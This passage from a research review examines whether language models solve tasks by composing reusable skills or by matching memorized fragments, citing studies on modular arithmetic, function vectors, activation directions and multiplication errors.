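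This is a clear picture of skills at work, but the task makes such a division of labor hard to avoid, because the prompt names every function and only attention can bring each name to the position where the model writes the next symbol. Both tests also only observe the network. The evidence would be stronger if disabling one small part made the model fail at only one function.

### Three skills in modular arithmetic

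*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on some arithmetic tasks and tested it on others. Each prompt lists number triples x, y, z, where z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. The numbers a and b define the task and stay the same throughout a prompt, but the prompt doesn't state them. There are 29² = 841 such tasks.

Suppose a is 2 and b is 3. The example x = 10, y = 5 gives 35, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 29. If the query is x = 20, y = 10, the model can double the 6 and answer 12 without working out a or b. This shortcut, which the researchers call ratio matching, works only when the query is a multiple of an example. For x = 11, y = 7, the model can instead add the results of two examples. The first example gives 6 and x = 1, y = 2 gives 8, so the answer is 14.

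These methods need three skills: multiplying, adding, and representing numbers in a form that suits remainders. A model with two transformer blocks (each an attention layer and a feed-forward layer) and one with four both learned to represent numbers this way and to multiply, but only the larger model learned to add well. With about ten examples in the prompt, the larger model solved nearly every query on new tasks, while the smaller one still relied on ratio matching.

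The researchers found structures inside the models that fit these skills. One attention head, a unit within an attention layer, arranges the numbers 1 to 28 in a circle where each step multiplies by 27 and takes the remainder after division by 29. Starting from 1, one step leads to 27, two steps to 4 and three steps to 21. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their steps, so 27 × 4 is 1 + 2 = 3 steps, or 21. After a later feed-forward layer, inputs with the same ratio of y to x have similar activations, as ratio matching requires. In the last block of the four-block model, given enough examples, inputs group by the value of ax + by instead.

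Here the named skills also explain a failure, since the smaller model lacks the addition skill and fails on exactly the queries that need it. But the researchers started from the arithmetic that the task requires and looked for structures that matched it. They acknowledge that they don't understand every component of the deeper models.

Training also had to be carefully arranged, because the models learned nothing from random batches. The researchers chose tasks in related groups of four and gave every task in a batch the same inputs. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) keeps this arrangement for the same reason. Even with this arrangement, a six-block model needed at least 256 training tasks to solve new ones, and with exactly 256 it gained the ability and later lost it.

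### Function vectors

Nobody knows in advance which skills to look for in a large language model, so researchers start from tasks the model can already do. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, examples of tasks such as finding antonyms, and recorded the average output of each of its 448 attention heads. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to make the task unrecognizable, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If the correct answer became more likely, that head carried information about the task.

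A task's function vector is the list of numbers you get by adding up ten heads' average outputs for that task. These are the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks.

Next they gave the model a single word with no examples, and added the function vector to its internal state about a third of the way through the network. On words that the models get right with ten examples, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The antonym vector also worked when GPT-J had to complete an ordinary sentence about what a word means, raising the share of completions that gave the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55%.

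This is causal evidence that the model represents a task in a form that researchers can move from one prompt to another. But the vector has little effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation that subsequent layers carry out, and it doesn't seem to contain the skill itself. It also doesn't always match the task that people had in mind. For example, the English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue the whole sentence in French.

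Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to copy the first country, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. The researchers built a vector for naming the capital of the last country as follows:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The table compares this sum, for GPT-J, with ten ordinary examples and with a function vector taken directly from the combined task.

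| Task, applied to the last item (% correct) | Ten examples | Direct vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the capitalized first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalize | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Country to capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Product to company | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Present to past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Singular to plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| English to French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

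The sum did better than ten examples on three of the eight tasks and better than the direct vector on every task except French, but most of the sums scored below 50%. Each sum combines choosing an item with performing an operation on it, which Todd and colleagues suggest may be separate mechanisms. None applies one operation to the result of another, such as finding an antonym and then translating it, so they provide little evidence about this harder kind of composition.

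*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors work mostly at the colon just before an answer, and that the researchers could not get them to work in Gemma 3 without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors in GPT-2 from different heads, those whose output on a task differs most from their output on ordinary text.

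### Taking the steps or skipping them

Function vectors can start a task, but they don't show how the model gets to the answer. In a broader comparison of tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the English antonym appears along the way when Llama 3 3B gives antonyms in Spanish, but the director doesn't appear when it gives directors' birth years. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words and recorded the intermediate answer's best rank across layers.

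On 82% of the problems, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some point or never came near the top ten. Tasks with the same form could leave different traces, as happened with adding 10 to a number before doubling it and adding 100 before doubling it. Whether the model took the intermediate step was only weakly related to its accuracy on a task.

The meanings of the words predicted the route better. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the input's embedding brings it close to the answer. The intermediate answer appeared less often in tasks where this worked better, and this accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. The comparison covered only 12 tasks, but four other models gave similar results.

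Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats whatever it represents well after training as a basic unit and composes only the rest. If so, "find the birth year of a film's director" may be one skill for the model, although people see two. They did not test whether taking the intermediate step helps with unfamiliar combinations, as skill composition would imply. They found two routes, but they report that another 2025 study, *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, saw signs of intermediate steps in all its tasks.

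### Skills found in the model's activations

If the model's units of skill differ from people's, researchers could try to find them without human labels. Kang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to a model's activations on 50,000 mathematics solutions and treated the resulting directions as skills. GPT-5 then described each direction by comparing the solutions at its two ends.

| Direction | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
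|---|---|---|
| First | Symbolic calculus vs. conceptual discrete reasoning | Combinatorial strategy proofs vs. symbolic calculus |
| Second | Elementary numeric computation vs. advanced theory | Elementary numeric computation vs. abstract theorems |
| Third | Short arithmetic answers vs. long rigorous proofs | Abstract proofs vs. concrete numbers and geometry |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the two models organize the same data differently, partly because calculus is at the positive end of Llama's first direction and the negative end of Qwen's. But principal component analysis assigns positive and negative arbitrarily, and combinatorics is a branch of discrete mathematics. The first two directions look much alike. Llama also has a direction that separates rigorous from speculative reasoning, with no clear match in Qwen, but the paper lists ten directions for Llama and only five for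 Qwen.

The main test was whether these directions help to choose training data. The researchers split the solutions into the half closest to each end of a direction, and used short pilot runs on 1,000 examples to choose which half to fine-tune on. Llama3-8B scored 49.3% on 500 problems from MATH when trained on the best half, 45.5% when trained on the most difficult solutions, and 41.4% when trained on a random half.

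They also compared their method with Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training (STAT), a 2025 method from a team including He and Panigrahi of AdaptMI. STAT profiles skills with human-readable labels and chooses training data to match. One version selects problems from MATH, and the other uses new examples written by GPT-4o mini. Each row of the table is for training on 10,000 examples. AMC is a set of harder competition problems.

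| Training data for Qwen2.5-3B (% correct) | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 |
| STAT, selected from MATH | 31.0 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| STAT, newly written | 59.0 | 85.0 | 25.0 |
| Best activation direction | 60.8 | 84.5 | 28.0 |

The activation method beats the better version of STAT by about nine problems on MATH-500 but does slightly worse on GSM8K. It also draws on long solutions by strong reasoning models, whereas the weaker version of STAT uses the short solutions that come with MATH. Even randomly chosen examples beat that weaker version by 19 points on MATH-500. A fair comparison of the two definitions of a skill would apply STAT's labels to the same pool of solutions.

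### Why better training data don't identify the skills

Even a large, clean gain would show only that a direction is useful for sorting training examples. Solutions can differ in length, style or difficulty, and any of these may affect both a model's activations and how much another model learns from the solutions. Among the Llama directions, the most successful end was the one GPT-5 described as "speculative, ad hoc reasoning", which sounds more like a style of working than a skill that solves mathematics problems.

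A more puzzling result is that 19 of the 20 halves gave Llama a higher average score than a random half did. Each direction splits the whole pool in two, and a random half mixes solutions from both sides, so in nearly every case training on either side alone beat training on a mixture. If a direction separated a useful skill from a less useful one, one half should help and the other should hurt. Perhaps Llama learns better from solutions that resemble one another, whatever they have in common.

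The directions may not need to come from the model being trained, either. Kang and colleagues report that Qwen averaged 50.8% when they chose its training data with a direction found in Llama, and 50.6% with one found in Qwen itself. However, the paper elsewhere lists the Llama direction's scores under one of Qwen's own directions, so one of the labels may be wrong.

The researchers also ran a better test by changing the model's activations directly. When they added the first direction to a Llama model's activations as it worked on MATH-500, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. But subtracting the direction also raised the share, to 74.2%. The directions clearly affect what the model does, but if adding and subtracting one both help, it is hard to interpret either change as supplying a particular skill.

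### Matching fragments instead of combining skills

Nouha Dziri and her colleagues proposed a rival account in *Faith and Fate*. In their view, a model matches parts of a calculation to ones in its training data and combines the memorized results, rather than applying general operations and using each result in the next step.

To compute 7 × 49, someone with the relevant skills multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 before the 3 to get 343. They can do the same with any other digits. A model that matches fragments of its training data can also answer 343 if that data contained enough of this calculation, but it will struggle when a problem combines familiar operations in an unfamiliar way.

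Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. The model was nearly perfect on problem sizes it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, even when trained to write out each step. On one size not in its training data, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps, so it must have reached many of these answers without relying on the steps as written.

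A model can get the last digit of a product right without doing the rest of the multiplication, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. This explains some of the model's partial successes. The researchers used this kind of reasoning to predict which digits models would get right, and the predictions held up.

They also argue that errors accumulate. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most c. On long problems, its success rate then settles at no more than

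c / (c + ε)

If ε is 2% and c is 0.1%, the limit is about 5%. If the model detects its mistakes often enough to raise c to 10%, the limit is about 83%. The argument therefore applies mainly to models that recover from mistakes only by luck. It also doesn't favor fragments over skills, because errors accumulate in the same way when a model combines imperfect skills.

The paper's GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores are now of historical interest. The evidence for the account was always indirect, because the researchers could not access the models' activations.

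### Where the two accounts differ

| Test | Skill composition predicts | Fragment matching predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar skills, connected in an unfamiliar way | Success | Failure, unless training contained similar connections |
| Familiar skill in an unfamiliar position | Success | Failure |
| Written steps, each one familiar | Success | Success |
| Longer problems | More errors | More errors |

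In the function-chain experiment, each function appeared only at its own place in the chain during training. After training on 100 such chains, the model got every symbol right when the functions kept their places, but only 10–13% right when any of them moved. Adding chains with functions out of place to the training data raised accuracy considerably, though not to 100%. So the model had not learned the functions as skills it could use anywhere in a chain, at least not from the original data.

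Chang and colleagues made the fragment account precise enough to test. Suppose that in the training examples, 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 always lead to the same answer when the next step is the same. A learner can treat the two sums as interchangeable. If it has seen that (3 + 4) × 6 is 42, it can answer (5 + 2) × 6 without knowing how to add. The researchers define pattern matching as generalization by substitutions like this, so they can calculate in advance which test problems pattern matching can solve.

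The tasks use random tables instead of real arithmetic, to block other ways of generalizing. Accuracy stayed at chance on problems outside the reach of pattern matching, but no learner could have solved those, because they need a table entry that was missing from training. The problems within reach are more informative, because training included every step they needed. A model that had learned the two tables as separate skills should have solved them, however few examples showed that two fragments were interchangeable. The small transformers depended on such examples, which favors the fragment account.

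For a two-step task, doubling the number of symbols required about 4.8 times as many training examples. Making the model bigger hardly helped, since this factor was about the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For a three-step task, the factor was about 6, or 3.4 if the model learned to write out its steps.

Real arithmetic offers shortcuts that random tables don't, because the order of two numbers in a sum doesn't matter and addition works the same way at every step. Chang and colleagues list these as two further kinds of generalization, so their results show limits on pattern matching, not on language models in general.

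The reinforcement-learning experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues favor skill composition, since the gains carried over to new problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues also knew all of their model's training data, which makes it harder to attribute the success to unnoticed fragments. But both studies rewarded models for combining skills during training, so they show that models can learn to do this, not that models do it by default.

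The two accounts become almost impossible to tell apart as the fragments get smaller. If a fragment is a single operation, joining fragments is the same as combining skills. Bogin and colleagues' local structures fall in between, because each one includes an operation and its nearest neighbors.

Looking inside the model doesn't easily settle whether it composes skills or matches patterns. In Chang and colleagues' networks, activations formed groups according to the result of the first step, and interventions confirmed that these groups affected the answer. But the tasks left pattern matching as the main way to generalize, so the English antonym that Khandelwal and Pavlick found as an intermediate step toward a Spanish one is compatible with both explanations. The groups also didn't always correspond to words, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting the lack of a readable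 trace of the film director.

In one of Chang and colleagues' tasks, both steps used the same input. The networks then grouped their internal representations by the combination of that input and the first result, instead of by the first result alone. After extremely long training, a network got 96% of these problems right but still had no single representation of the first result. Someone who saw only its answers would probably conclude that it computes the first step and passes the result to the second.

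A more decisive test would take the result of one skill, produced in a setting where a second skill has never been used, and insert it where the second skill normally receives its input. If the second skill is a reusable part, it should work as usual. The experiment that swapped separately trained soft prompts was loosely similar, and most of the combinations failed.
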